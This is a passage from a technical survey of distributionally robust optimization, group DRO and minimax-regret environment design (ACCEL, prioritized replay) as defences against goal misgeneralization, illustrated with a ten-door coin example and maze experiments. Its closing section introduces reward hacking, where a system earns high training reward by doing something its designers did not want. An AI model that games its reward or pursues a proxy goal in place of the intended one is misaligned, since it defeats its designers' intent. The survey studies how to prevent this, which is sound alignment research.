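| | Proxy | Follows the coin, fails in bad light |
|---|---|---|
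| Error rate in training | 2% | 3% |
| Worst-case loss, $k=10$ | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Worst-case loss, $k=45$ | 0.9 | 1 |
| Error rate in deployment | 90% | 3% |

At $k=45$ the set contains the deployment distribution, so the bound on deployment loss is valid for both agents. But a designer who chose the agent with the lower worst-case loss would choose the proxy, which fails thirty times as often in deployment. The set also contains distributions in which every room is badly lit, and nothing in its construction makes those less relevant than distributions with displaced coins.

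Real classifiers train on smoother losses such as cross-entropy, and Hu and colleagues prove two results for these. The first assumes that the model can represent any function, that training has access to the true distribution and that $\phi$ is differentiable. Worst-case training with a common type of loss, including cross-entropy, then gives the most likely answer under the training distribution for every input that has weight in the worst-case distribution, which is the same answer average-case training is meant to give. The second result covers finite data and any differentiable model with a single numerical output, including deep networks. A stationary point of worst-case training is also a stationary point of average-case training with a steeper loss, which puts more emphasis on cases that already have a high loss and so gives outliers more influence.

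Reweighting can still be useful for the ten doors despite these theorems. With *a* = 0.02 and no noise, the intended rule is the best classifier for the training distribution, so it is optimal under both objectives. But when every available model makes some errors, an adversary that can freely reweight individual cases can't distinguish errors that will become common from errors that will stay rare.

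### Why known groups escape the result

Hu and colleagues propose giving the adversary one weight per group, which assumes that only the proportions of the groups change. Errors and correct answers in the same group then share a weight, so the averaging step in the proof no longer works, and the worst-case loss depends on how the errors are spread across groups. For a small chi-squared budget $r$, the earlier variance formula applies with groups in place of cases. The worst-case loss is $e(\theta)$ plus $\sqrt r$ times the standard deviation of the error rate across groups, with each group weighted by its share of the training data. Suppose the groups are "coin behind door 10" and "coin elsewhere". The proxy's worst-case loss is $0.02+0.14\sqrt r$, while the agent that fails in bad light stays at 0.03 because its error rate is the same in both groups. The proxy is therefore correctly ranked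 as worse once $r$ exceeds about 0.005.

Grouping the rooms by lighting would produce the opposite result. The proxy would have a 2% error rate in both groups, while the other agent would fail in every badly lit room. The grouping therefore has to correctly reflect how deployment might differ from training.

Hu and colleagues compared the approaches on eight data sets, using linear models and a KL budget of 0.5. On the Adult data set, average-case training and unrestricted reweighting both led to an error rate of 30.4% under an adverse shift in class proportions. Training with the classes as groups lowered this to 19.1%, but raised the error rate without any shift from 15.3% to 18.7%. On the satimage data set, using groups made almost no difference (39.6%, against 39.5% for average-case training).

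### Group DRO

Sagawa and colleagues applied the idea to deep networks with a method called group DRO. It minimizes the worst-case loss over the mixture set, which is the loss in the group with the highest loss. Each group is a combination of a correct label and a value of the misleading feature, such as "waterbird on land". The training algorithm uses the group labels, but they aren't part of the network's input.

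1. Draw a training case and look up its group $g$.
2. Multiply the group's weight $q_g$ by $e^{\eta\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the network's current loss on the case and $\eta$ is a small step size.
3. Rescale the weights of all groups so that they add up to 1.
4. Update the network by a gradient step on this case, scaled by $q_g$.

In the ten-door example with two groups, suppose the weights start equal and $\eta$ is 0.01. While the model follows the proxy, cases with the coin behind door 10 have zero loss and leave the weights unchanged. After 100 cases with displaced coins, that group's weight rises from 50% to 73%. Sagawa and colleagues found these gradual updates more stable than an earlier method that always switched to the worst group. They also prove, for convex losses but not for neural networks, that the averaged parameters approach the best worst-case loss, with an error that shrinks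 in proportion to one over the square root of the number of steps.

They tested group DRO on Waterbirds and on CelebA, which has 162,770 training photographs of celebrities. The CelebA task is to recognize blond hair, which is much rarer among the men. The smallest group has 1,387 photographs of blond men. The table shows accuracy in the worst group on new photographs.

| | Waterbirds, average-case | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, average-case | CelebA, group DRO |
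|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

With standard settings, group DRO helped somewhat on Waterbirds and not at all on CelebA. It had a large advantage only when the researchers kept the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, either by stopping training early or by raising the usual penalty on large parameters by a factor of 10,000 for Waterbirds and 1,000 for CelebA. Average accuracy stayed above 91% for every network in the table.

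### Memorized counterexamples

The standard settings failed because the networks had memorized the training pictures. They classified at least 99.9% of the pictures in every group correctly, so no group had a high loss for the adversary to emphasize. Memorizing a picture of a waterbird on land doesn't teach a network to ignore the background in new pictures.

The same can happen with the ten doors if rooms differ in irrelevant details, such as wallpaper pattern. A large network could open door 10 by default and memorize the wallpaper and the right door for each of the 200 or so rooms with displaced coins. Its loss would be zero under every reweighting of the sample, but it would still open the wrong door in about 90% of deployment cases. The sample contains too few displaced coins to represent the distributions the designer wants to cover, so a near-perfect worst-case loss on it doesn't satisfy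 the fourth premise of the defense.

Strong regularization limits what a network can memorize, which forces a tradeoff in accuracy between groups. On Waterbirds, average-case training with a strong penalty got only 35.7% of the worst group's training pictures right. Group DRO with the same penalty got 97.5% right, and much of the improvement carried over to new pictures.

Small groups remain easier to overfit. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of each group, where $n_g$ is the group's size and the designer tunes $C$. At the best value for Waterbirds, $C=2$, this adds 0.27 to the loss for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to the loss for the largest group, which has 3,498 pictures. Together with the strong penalty, this adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

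*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) explains mathematically why reweighting loses its effect. In a linear model with more parameters than training cases, trained on squared error, each gradient step adds a weighted combination of the training inputs to the parameters. Reweighting changes the combination, but if the inputs are linearly independent, only one set of parameters that such steps can reach from a given starting point fits every case exactly. Any reweighting that brings the training error to zero therefore produces the same model as average-case training from the same start.

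Zhai and colleagues extend this result to very wide networks with smooth units, if the learning rate is small and the weight of each case settles at a positive value. They also show that regularization changes the outcome only if it noticeably worsens the fit to the training data, which agrees with Sagawa and colleagues' experiments. The theorem does not cover adversaries that alter the inputs, as in the method of Sinha and colleagues, because altered inputs let the parameters move in new directions.

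### Balancing the data or retraining the last layer

A designer may not need an adversary if the main task is to give rare groups more influence. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tested two simpler methods in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. One samples every group equally often. The other discards cases from the larger groups until every group is the size of the smallest, which for Waterbirds leaves 224 of the 4,795 pictures. They used the two image tasks, CivilComments, where a classifier identifies toxic online comments, and MultiNLI, where it judges whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another. In MultiNLI, words such as "never" misleadingly suggest a contradiction.

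| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-case training | 85.5% | 79.7% | 61.3% | 67.6% |
| Equal sampling of groups | 87.6% | 84.3% | 72.0% | 69.6% |
| Discarding down to the smallest group | 89.1% | 85.6% | 71.8% | 68.9% |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 69.9% | 78.0% |

Group DRO was clearly better only on MultiNLI. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that the misleading words in that dataset help classify only a small proportion of the sentence pairs. Sagawa and colleagues had also found equal sampling much worse than group DRO on MultiNLI, but only slightly worse on Waterbirds. Discarding data was about seven times faster per pass than group DRO.

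In the first row, average-case training reached 85.5% on Waterbirds, up from 63.7% in the most thorough comparison by Sagawa and colleagues. Idrissi and colleagues searched a different range of settings and chose the best by worst-group accuracy on held-out data. Much of the apparent benefit of a robust objective can therefore come from tuning.

Kirichenko and colleagues change even less of the training. They train a network in the ordinary way, then retrain only its last layer on a small dataset in which every group is equally common. The earlier layers usually represent both the bird and the background, so the new last layer only has to weight them differently. A comparison in *SAGE* (2026) lists worst-group accuracies of 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA for this method, compared with 89.9% and 88.9% for group DRO.

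Last-layer retraining can sometimes work even if the original training data contained no counterexamples. Kirichenko and colleagues made pictures with a simple digit in the top half and a harder object in the bottom half, and the two always agreed in training. The resulting networks had zero accuracy on the worst group. Retraining on a balanced set recovered high accuracy when the harder object was another digit or an item of clothing, but was less successful with cars and trucks. The method only works if the network still represents features of the intended goal, and the CoinRun agents that Trinh and colleagues studied may have represented the coin too faintly. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, 2023) found that on medical data the method can improve accuracy on the worst group but leaves the classifier susceptible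 to misleading features.

### Methods without group labels

Labeling the misleading feature in every training case is expensive, and possible only if someone has identified that feature, so several methods try to infer the groups instead. Just Train Twice, which Idrissi and colleagues included in their tests, trains a network briefly and then gives extra weight to the cases it got wrong. In the ten-door example, if the first network follows the proxy, its errors are exactly the cases with displaced coins. With *a* = 0 it makes no errors, so the second round is the same as the first. Across the four benchmarks, Just Train Twice averaged 74.1% accuracy in the worst group, barely above the 73.5% of average-case training. Balancing the classes, which also requires no group labels for training, reached 76.2%.

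Later results are better. *SAGE* lists 88.7% on Waterbirds for DISC, which uses no group labels, only about a point below group DRO. But the term "no group labels" can be misleading, because some methods that train without them still need them for validation. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) places Just Train Twice and last-layer retraining in this category, separate from methods that need group labels for all the training data and methods that need none. In the comparisons of *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025), even methods that train without group labels use them to select the final network.

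When Idrissi and colleagues skipped this selection step and chose networks by average accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 percentage points, depending on the method. In the earlier example, average accuracy on held-out data would also favor the proxy (98%) over the agent that fails in bad light (97%). A handful of labels may not be enough to correct this. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) attributes erratic results to validation sets with only two cases per minority group. On one of its artificial tasks, average accuracy across groups was 51.1% without correction, 52.1% with last-layer retraining, 61.3% with group DRO and 94.5% with CFKD, a method that uses no group labels.

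Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, use no true group labels in training or model selection. Their models predict an outcome for a table row by comparing it with labeled rows. In a simulation where two of four groups made up 90% of the labeled rows, such a model averaged about 66% accuracy across groups but only 31% in the worst one. Kim and colleagues cluster the model's internal representations within each class, treat the clusters as groups and apply group DRO while adjusting 0.016% of the parameters. In the simulation, the typical share of attention that rows from small groups gave to labeled rows from their own group rose from 23% to 56%. On five real benchmarks, the method's average worst-group accuracy was substantially higher than that of other robust methods without group labels.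 This suggests that estimated groups can provide some of the structure that an unrestricted divergence ball lacks. However, clustering can only find groups that the representation already separates.

Wrong labels are more dangerous when the adversary concentrates weight on rare cases. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports that Waterbirds contains mislabeled pictures, and tests methods with up to 60% of labels wrong in the minority groups. If 60% of displaced coins in the ten-door example were labeled "door 10", the intended rule would have a loss of 0.6 in that group and the proxy 0.4. Both group DRO and average-case training would then select the proxy.

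### Shifts in tabular data

Researchers design most of these benchmarks around a feature they already suspect. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) instead examined shifts that occur naturally in census and traffic data, such as those between US states. They attributed any drop in accuracy on inputs common in both distributions to conditional shift, and the rest of the drop to input shift. Conditional shift was the main cause in 80% of the 169 pairs of distributions where accuracy dropped by more than 8 percentage points.

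Wang, Liu, Cui and Namkoong revised the study in August 2025, expanding it to 8 data sets, 172 distribution pairs, 45 methods and 90,000 configurations. Conditional shifts were again the most common. Robust methods did no better than ordinary ones, and model class and hyperparameter tuning mattered more than the radius.

One reason may be that the adversary prepares models for the wrong shifts. In *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, Namkoong finds that the worst distributions that 10,000 DRO models were trained on did not match those of real target states. Training tree-based models on the worst distribution from a KL ball improved accuracy in the worst of 50 states but considerably reduced accuracy across the states as a whole.

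Better data can help where reweighting doesn't. A model that predicted income from Californian census data was 81.7% accurate in California and 71.4% accurate in Puerto Rico. Liu and colleagues then added a column related to English-language ability, which reweighting the original table could not have supplied, and accuracy was 81.8% in California and 79.7% in Puerto Rico. In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) similarly found that 32 labeled examples from the new environment were enough to improve networks that used a language model's representation of each row. On a task about public health insurance, the improvement averaged 5.4 percentage points across the 500 hardest shifts.

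The failure of robust methods under conditional shifts is only indirect evidence about goal misgeneralization, which is closer to input shift. Liu and colleagues simulated one input shift by training mostly on people aged 25 or under and testing mostly on older people. An ordinary tree-based model lost 11.2 percentage points of accuracy, and robust methods also had large losses. Some evidence favors DRO. *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs* (2025) introduces a DRO-style training method that ranked first most often across 14 tabular data sets, though the researchers had chosen those data sets for features that suit DRO, such as imbalanced classes or a marked difference between training and test data.

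## Worst-case regret in reinforcement learning

The defense is easier to apply in a simulator than to a fixed data set, because a simulator can produce situations that the training data lack and calculate the intended reward in each. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used simulated mazes to test whether minimax regret, a worst-case objective, prevents goal misgeneralization. This is the most direct test of such an objective so far. Their agents need skill even to reach the wrong place, so the mazes resemble CoinRun more closely than any classifier does.

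### Levels and distinguishing levels

A level is one complete configuration of an environment, such as a maze layout with a starting position and a piece of cheese. The agent sees the whole level. Write $V(\pi,x)$ for the expected return (total discounted reward) of policy $\pi$ in level $x$ under the intended goal, and

$$G(\pi,x)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi',x)-V(\pi,x)$$

for its regret. For a distribution of levels $Q$, $V(\pi,Q)$ and $G(\pi,Q)$ are the averages over $Q$.

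A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. Training on such levels does not penalize pursuit of the proxy goal. A level is $C$-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best return for the intended goal by more than $C$. The definition requires only one such policy because others may do well on the intended goal by luck. For example, if walls block the location the agent must reach under the proxy goal, every policy is equally good at the proxy goal, including those that achieve the intended goal by collecting the cheese.

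Abdel Sadek and colleagues study a shift in which $C$-distinguishing levels make up a share $a$ of training and a larger share $b$ of deployment. The remaining levels in both are non-distinguishing. In the ten-door example, each position of the coin is a level, $a$ is 0.02 and $b$ is 0.9. If the right door has a return of 1 and a wrong door has a return of 0, the proxy falls short by 1 in each distinguishing level, so $C$ can be any number below 1.

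### Two theorems

The first theorem, mentioned earlier, concerns average-case training accurate to within $\varepsilon$. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and $a\le\varepsilon$, such training may return a policy that is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment but falls short on the intended goal by more than $bC$.

The proof constructs a policy that, in each distinguishing level, follows a proxy-optimal policy that falls short by more than $C$. In all other levels, it follows any proxy-optimal policy. By definition, it has no shortfall in the non-distinguishing levels, and its shortfall in each distinguishing level is at most 1. Its average shortfall in training is therefore at most $a$, which is within the tolerance. In deployment, it falls short by more than $C$ in a share $b$ of levels.

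The second theorem concerns training that comes within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest achievable worst-case regret, where the adversary may choose any distribution of levels at all. Every policy $\hat\pi$ that such training can return is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal in deployment:

$$\max_{\pi}V(\pi,D)-V(\hat\pi,D)=G(\hat\pi,D)\le\max_Q G(\hat\pi,Q)\le\min_\pi\max_Q G(\pi,Q)+\varepsilon=\varepsilon .$$

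The two inequalities are those of the five-premise argument, with regret in place of loss. The equalities hold because the agent sees the level, so a single policy can be optimal, with zero regret, in every level. The training share $a$ doesn't appear. The theorem rules out the first theorem's misgeneralizing policy whenever $\varepsilon$ is at most $bC$. Conversely, a policy that is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal under every possible distribution of levels has a worst-case regret of at most $\varepsilon$.

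The same $\varepsilon$ is much harder to reach in the second theorem. An adversary that may choose any distribution can put all the probability on one level, so the policy has to be within $\varepsilon$ of optimal in every level. The mazes in the experiments have 169 cells that may each contain a wall, which allows more than $10^{50}$ layouts. A policy that solved all but one of them would still have a worst-case regret close to 1.

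Real adversaries are also imperfect. If the adversary always finds a distribution whose regret is within $\eta$ of the highest, the bound becomes $\varepsilon+\eta$. In the ten-door example with *a* = 0, the proxy's worst-case regret is 1, but an adversary limited to training levels finds a regret of 0, so $\eta$ is 1 and the bound is vacuous.

The theorem also assumes access to distinguishing levels and a correct reward in them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues justify the first assumption by pointing to simulators and to learned models that generate environments. For the second, they suggest that future methods could treat the intended goal as uncertain in rare levels.

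A regret guarantee also bounds only the shortfall from the optimum. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* objects to this because such a shortfall may be a missed benefit or actual harm. If the best policy would achieve 1, an agent with a regret of 0.5 is useful when the situation without any agent is worth 0, but makes things worse when that situation is worth 0.9. The paper therefore proposes the value without an agent as the threshold for harm. Minimax regret rules out harm only if the regret bound $\varepsilon$ is below the gap between the optimum and that threshold.

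### Why worst-case return is not enough

Plain DRO would maximize worst-case return without considering regret. If the ten-door example had an additional level in which the coin's door is locked, every policy would have a return of 0 on that level. An adversary that can choose any distribution of levels would put all its weight there, so every policy would have the same worst-case return and the objective couldn't distinguish between them.

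| Policy | Worst-case return, no locked door | Worst-case return, with the locked door | Worst-case regret, with the locked door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the coin's door | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always opens door 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Always opens door 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Like the empty rooms earlier, the locked door adds no regret. The adversary instead picks a level where the policy could have done better, and the proxy still has a regret of 1.

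The level can do damage even if it is solvable. Suppose the lock sticks, so that the coin's door opens only 30% of the time. No policy can then have a worst-case return above 0.3. Consider a policy that always tries the coin's door in the room with the sticking lock. Elsewhere, it follows the coin only 30% of the time and otherwise opens door 10. This policy also achieves 0.3, so it counts as optimal under worst-case return, but it fails in 63% of deployment cases. Its regret is 0.7, so it is not optimal under minimax regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that worst-case return gives no incentive to do better in any level than the best policy can do in the worst one.

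They also tested return-minimizing adversaries in two of their environments. In one, around 18% of the ordinary training levels were unsolvable because walls cut off the cheese, but in most runs about 80% of the levels the adversary stored for training were unsolvable. The agents did badly even in ordinary levels, probably because they almost never received a reward to learn from.

### Three gridworlds, three training methods

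In all three environments, a mouse moves through a randomly generated maze.

- Cheese in the Corner rewards reaching the cheese, which is usually in the top left corner. The proxy goal is to reach the corner.
- Cheese on a Dish has the same reward, but the cheese usually lies on a dish, which may be anywhere. The proxy goal is to reach the dish. The network's input marks the dish six times and the cheese once, to encourage the agent to learn the proxy.
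- Keys and Chests rewards opening chests, each of which uses up a key. Ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key makes sense. Distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, and an agent that values keys for themselves wastes time on them.

The average-case method is domain randomization, which trains on fresh levels drawn from the fixed training distribution. The other two methods belong to unsupervised environment design, in which an adversary keeps adapting the training levels to the agent. Prioritized level replay draws levels from the same distribution, estimates the agent's regret in each and stores those with the highest regret. The agent trains only on stored levels. ACCEL does the same, but also makes small random edits to stored levels and keeps the edited levels that have high regret. In the main experiments, edits could move walls but not turn an ordinary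 level into a distinguishing one.

Both adversaries need the regret of the current policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues calculated it by subtracting the policy's average return on a level from the best achievable return, which they estimated in one of two ways. The exact method computes the best return for each level, using a shortest-path calculation in the cheese mazes and a comparison of 21,600 possible collection orders in Keys and Chests. The sampled method uses the highest return that any attempt at the level has reached so far, and needs no special knowledge of the environment.

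### How rare distinguishing levels can be

The share of distinguishing levels in training ranged from 10% down to 1 in 100,000. The table is based on the finished agents' returns in distinguishing levels.

| | Cheese in the Corner | Cheese on a Dish | Keys and Chests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share that domain randomization needed | about 10% | about 1% | about 10% |
| ACCEL with exact regret | robust at every positive share tested | robust at every positive share tested | robust at every positive share tested |
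| ACCEL with sampled regret | better than randomization | better than randomization | worse than randomization |

The agents failed because they had learned the wrong goals. Those that did badly on distinguishing levels still did well on ordinary ones, and in the cheese mazes they reliably reached the corner or the dish. Randomization's 10% threshold is well above the 2% that was enough in CoinRun, which is another sign that no fixed share is safe.

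At the lowest share of distinguishing levels, the experimental settings imply that a run of 200 million training steps with either randomization or ACCEL draws roughly 1.6 million new levels, of which only about 16 are distinguishing. Randomization discards each of these after a single round, while ACCEL stores it, makes varied copies and trains on them until the regret falls. The defense relies on this mechanism, which worked in these mazes with very few examples. ACCEL took about twice as much computing time as randomization.

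Each of the less advanced combinations failed below a certain share. In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods were robust at 1%, but only some were below that. When the researchers moved the cheese through every open cell of one maze, several regret-trained agents had blind spots, positions where they did not get the cheese. By the second theorem's standard, a single blind spot means a high worst-case regret. The good results therefore show that training can fall well short of the theorem's conditions and still prevent most misgeneralization.

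Longer training helped randomization a little. In Cheese on a Dish with a share of 0.1%, it gradually stopped misgeneralizing as training continued past the usual 200 million steps. At lower shares, it still performed worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million.

The network's bias toward the proxy also affected the results. When the input marked the dish only once, every method was fairly robust, even with a small share of distinguishing levels. Marking the dish more times made agents trained with randomization much more likely to follow it, but had little effect on those trained with regret-based methods. The adversary selected distinguishing levels about as often in both cases, so it seems to compensate for a bias toward the proxy even if nobody knows the bias is there.

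### Why rare levels leave the proxy in place

Later work by Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, helps explain the thresholds. It uses a version of Cheese in the Corner without inner walls, where regret can be calculated exactly. In one run, the cheese was in the corner in about a third of episodes and at a random place in the rest. The agent went through three stages. It first moved up or left at random, wherever the cheese was. It then moved toward the top left region, passing through the cheese if possible. Finally, it went directly to the cheese. At each transition, regret dropped sharply and a measure of the policy's complexity rose.

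Their theory describes an idealized Bayesian learner that trades regret against complexity. For small amounts of experience it prefers a simple policy with higher regret, and it switches to the more complex policy after about $n$ episodes, where

$$\frac{n}{\log n}=\frac{\text{difference in complexity}}{\text{difference in regret}} .$$

For the ten doors, the difference in training regret between the proxy and the intended rule is *a*. If their complexities differ by 1, the learner switches from the proxy to the intended rule after about 13 episodes when *a* is 0.2, about 280 when it is 0.02 and about 4,200 when it is 0.002. An adversary that makes displaced coins more common should therefore shorten the proxy stage. But Elliott and colleagues did not test an adversary, and exactly how their idealized learner relates to ordinary gradient training is still an open question.

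Brown and Young also try to predict which goal a course of training will produce. They simulate how a few hidden variables, such as the value an agent places on a color or a shape, change during each training stage. The simulation predicted agents' choices well, even for kinds of training sequence that were not used to fit it. A designer could use such a model to look for likely proxies before training, which would complement an adversary that finds them during training.

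### Levels that training never contains

If the training distribution contains no distinguishing levels, prioritized replay has none to amplify, and neither does ACCEL if its edits preserve the type of level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore tried other kinds of edit in this setting. In one variant, the last edit moved the cheese to a random place or, in Keys and Chests, randomly made either keys or chests scarce. The adversary then filled its store with distinguishing levels and prevented misgeneralization with both regret estimators.

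In a more restricted variant, an edited level was only as likely to be distinguishing as a level drawn from the training distribution. This variant did worse than the standard version because edits tended to turn the rare distinguishing levels back into ordinary ones. The adversary therefore needs to be able either to create distinguishing levels or to preserve the few it has.

The zero-share result is the closest the experiments come to the original hope of finding a proxy that the training data cannot reveal. Someone had to include "move the cheese" among the editor's possible edits, just as the designer of a transport ball has to give that change a finite ground cost, but they could do so without suspecting that the agent was heading for the corner.

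### Estimating regret

ACCEL's failure in Keys and Chests shows how heavily the method depends on accurate regret estimates. The sampled estimator needs at least one high-return attempt, which an agent rarely achieves by chance in levels with few chests. ACCEL did even worse than plain replay in this environment, apparently because its greater freedom in choosing levels made biased estimates more harmful.

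This problem is especially serious for goal misgeneralization because the more consistently an agent follows the proxy, the longer its estimated regret tends to stay at 0. Suppose an agent in the ten-door example opens door 10 in 99% of attempts and one of the other nine doors at random in the rest. When the coin is behind door 3, the agent succeeds once in 900 attempts on average. Until the first success, the highest return so far is 0, so the estimated regret is also 0, although the true regret is almost 1. The agent needs about 620 attempts on that level to have an even chance of a success.

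*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an alternative called FARR, which trains a separate optimal policy for each level it evaluates. This approximates regret directly but takes a lot of computation, so a designer with limited compute has to choose between accurate estimates and many levels. An earlier method, PAIRED, trains one rival agent and estimates regret as the difference between the two agents' returns, which can be a poor approximation.

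Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, examine the two most common shortcuts for estimating regret. One scores a level by how far the agent exceeds its predicted return on average, although hard levels are those where it falls short. The other compares the best return so far with the agent's predicted return, and so has the same weakness as the sampled estimator. They propose measuring drops in the agent's predicted return during an attempt instead. If the prediction was high at some point and the outcome was poor, a better policy could probably have achieved a return of about that peak. In mazes where a few layouts require the agent to fetch a key first, this measure improved every method they tried it with. They also trained a generator that builds each maze while the agent explores it, and the generator's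 advantage grew with the size of the maze.

These tests measured ability, but the estimator looks suitable for misplaced goals too. An agent that confidently heads for an empty corner should predict a high return and then receive nothing. However, Mead and colleagues give a score of zero to any level that the agent has never solved, because its predictions may be too optimistic in impossible levels. That rule excludes the room with the locked door, but it also excludes the room with the coin behind door 3 until the agent has opened that door, because the two rooms can't be distinguished from failed attempts alone.

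Other work, such as *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026), ranks levels by learnability instead of estimated regret. Learnability favors levels the agent solves some of the time. Mead and colleagues give a common formula for it, $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate. It is highest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time. For the agent that opens door 3 once in 900 attempts, it is about 0.001. Learnability therefore gives almost no weight to levels where a proxy fails consistently, though it may be a good guide to what an agent can learn next. In 2025, Abdel Sadek and colleagues noted that nobody had yet studied learnability as a remedy for goal misgeneralization.

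### Regret stagnation

The second theorem assumes that the agent sees everything relevant about its level. Without that assumption, some regret may be unavoidable, and *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) shows that this can halt learning on other levels. Suppose the adversary can choose between ordinary mazes and T-shaped ones in which the goal is in the left or the right arm and the agent can't tell which. The correct arm earns 1 and the other −1, so the best an agent can do is guess, with an expected return of 0 and a regret of 1. In ordinary mazes regret never exceeds 0.9. The adversary therefore always picks the T-mazes, where the agent has nothing left to learn, and the agent never has to learn the ordinary ones. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation.

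The same thing happens in the ten-door example if some rooms are dark and the agent can't see the coin in them. In a dark room, the agent can do no better than open a door at random, which succeeds a tenth of the time and has a regret of 0.9. No policy can have a worst-case regret below that. Suppose a policy guesses in the dark, and in lit rooms follows the coin 10% of the time and otherwise opens door 10. Its worst-case regret is also 0.9, so it is optimal by this criterion, but it fails in 81% of lit deployment cases. If the coin in dark rooms is worth twice as much, the unavoidable regret rises to 1.8, and even an agent that guesses in the dark and always follows the proxy in lit rooms is optimal.

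Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend their theorem to such cases by adding a term to the bound:

$$\varepsilon+\Big(\min_\pi\max_Q G(\pi,Q)-\min_\pi G(\pi,D)\Big).$$

The term in brackets is the unavoidable regret under the worst distribution minus the unavoidable regret in deployment. If deployment has only lit rooms, this difference is 0.9, which makes the guarantee nearly useless.

As a remedy, Beukman and colleagues solve a series of games. The first is ordinary minimax regret. Each later game fixes the agent's behavior in every situation that can arise in the levels the adversary has already chosen, removes those levels, and minimizes the worst regret over the rest. No game raises the overall worst-case regret or the worst regret over the remaining levels. In the ten-door example, the first game settles what to do in the dark. The second covers only lit rooms, where the intended rule has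 zero regret and the proxy has a regret of 1.

One test of an approximate version used a game with 64 levers, one of which earns a reward. The agent could see which lever was correct in some levels but not in others, and the stakes were ten times higher when it could not. Replay with exact regret trained agents almost entirely on levels where the answer was hidden, and those agents could not use the answer when it was visible. Agents trained with the refined method guessed equally well when the answer was hidden and always chose correctly when it was visible. In a robotics test with unpredictable high-stakes levels mixed in, a simulated four-legged robot trained with the refined method scored 257 at walking, compared with −50 for one trained with replay.

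Beukman and colleagues designed these experiments to have unavoidable regret, and they note that stagnation has not been a major problem in most earlier benchmarks. One reason is that current regret estimates are imprecise. More accurate estimates would help the adversary find proxies, but would also make it favor dark rooms more strongly. The refined method also requires information about which situations can arise in which levels, and designers of large environments may not have it.

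### What a transport ball would change

The adversary in the second theorem can choose any distribution of levels, so no radius needs to be set, and the first premise holds for every deployment that the level space can describe. In the ten-door example, this is equivalent to using a transport ball of radius 9. Regret makes such a large set usable because impossible levels no longer hide the proxy.

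A smaller ball would limit the guarantee to deployment distributions inside it. The earlier rule for a radius that is too small also applies to expected regret, because expected regret is never negative. If the worst-case regret is at most $\varepsilon$ over a ball of radius 0.5, regret in a deployment 4.5 doors away is at most $9\varepsilon$.

A ball would help most against stagnation. Suppose all the training rooms are lit, with *a* = 0, and darkening a lit room has a ground cost of 90. A radius of 4.5 then lets the adversary darken at most 5% of rooms, which lowers the unavoidable worst-case regret from 0.9 to 0.045. The ball still contains the deployment distribution, so the trained agent's regret in deployment is at most $0.045+\varepsilon$. The designer has to know that darkness is unlikely but doesn't have to know about door 10.

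None of the tested adversaries was confined to a ball, although their limits resemble the sets described earlier. Prioritized replay can only change how often sampled levels occur, like an adversary in a divergence ball. ACCEL makes small edits to sampled levels, more like an adversary in a transport ball, but it can edit the same level repeatedly, so there is no fixed limit on how far it can move from the original.

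Abdel Sadek and colleagues restricted the cheese in distinguishing training levels to a square region around the corner, then tested agents with the cheese anywhere in the maze. Randomization did badly for every region size. The regret-based methods gave the restricted levels more weight, and in some cases their agents learned to find the cheese everywhere. Nearby counterexamples can thus be enough to teach the intended goal, but this depends on how the network generalizes, which a guarantee over the restricted set of levels would not cover.

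Beukman and colleagues mention two other ways to keep an adversary close to realistic conditions. One uses a small sample from the environment of interest to guide the choice of levels. The other, SAMPLR, trains on simulated outcomes that follow the true frequencies of things the agent can't see, to correct for the adversary's distortion of those frequencies. Both need information about deployment that a designer facing an unknown shift may not have.

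## Worst cases over rewards and human preferences

The adversaries in earlier sections change the training situations but keep the intended goal fixed. An adversary can instead change the reward, so that training favors policies that do acceptably under every goal the designers might have meant. Researchers have developed this approach mainly to counter reward hacking, in which a system earns a high training reward by doing something its designers did not want.

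Reward hacking starts from a wrong reward, so an adversary that chooses among alternative rewards addresses it directly. It is less clear how such an adversary would help with goal misgeneralization, where the reward already favors the intended goal but training contains too few cases in which pursuing a different goal would earn less reward.

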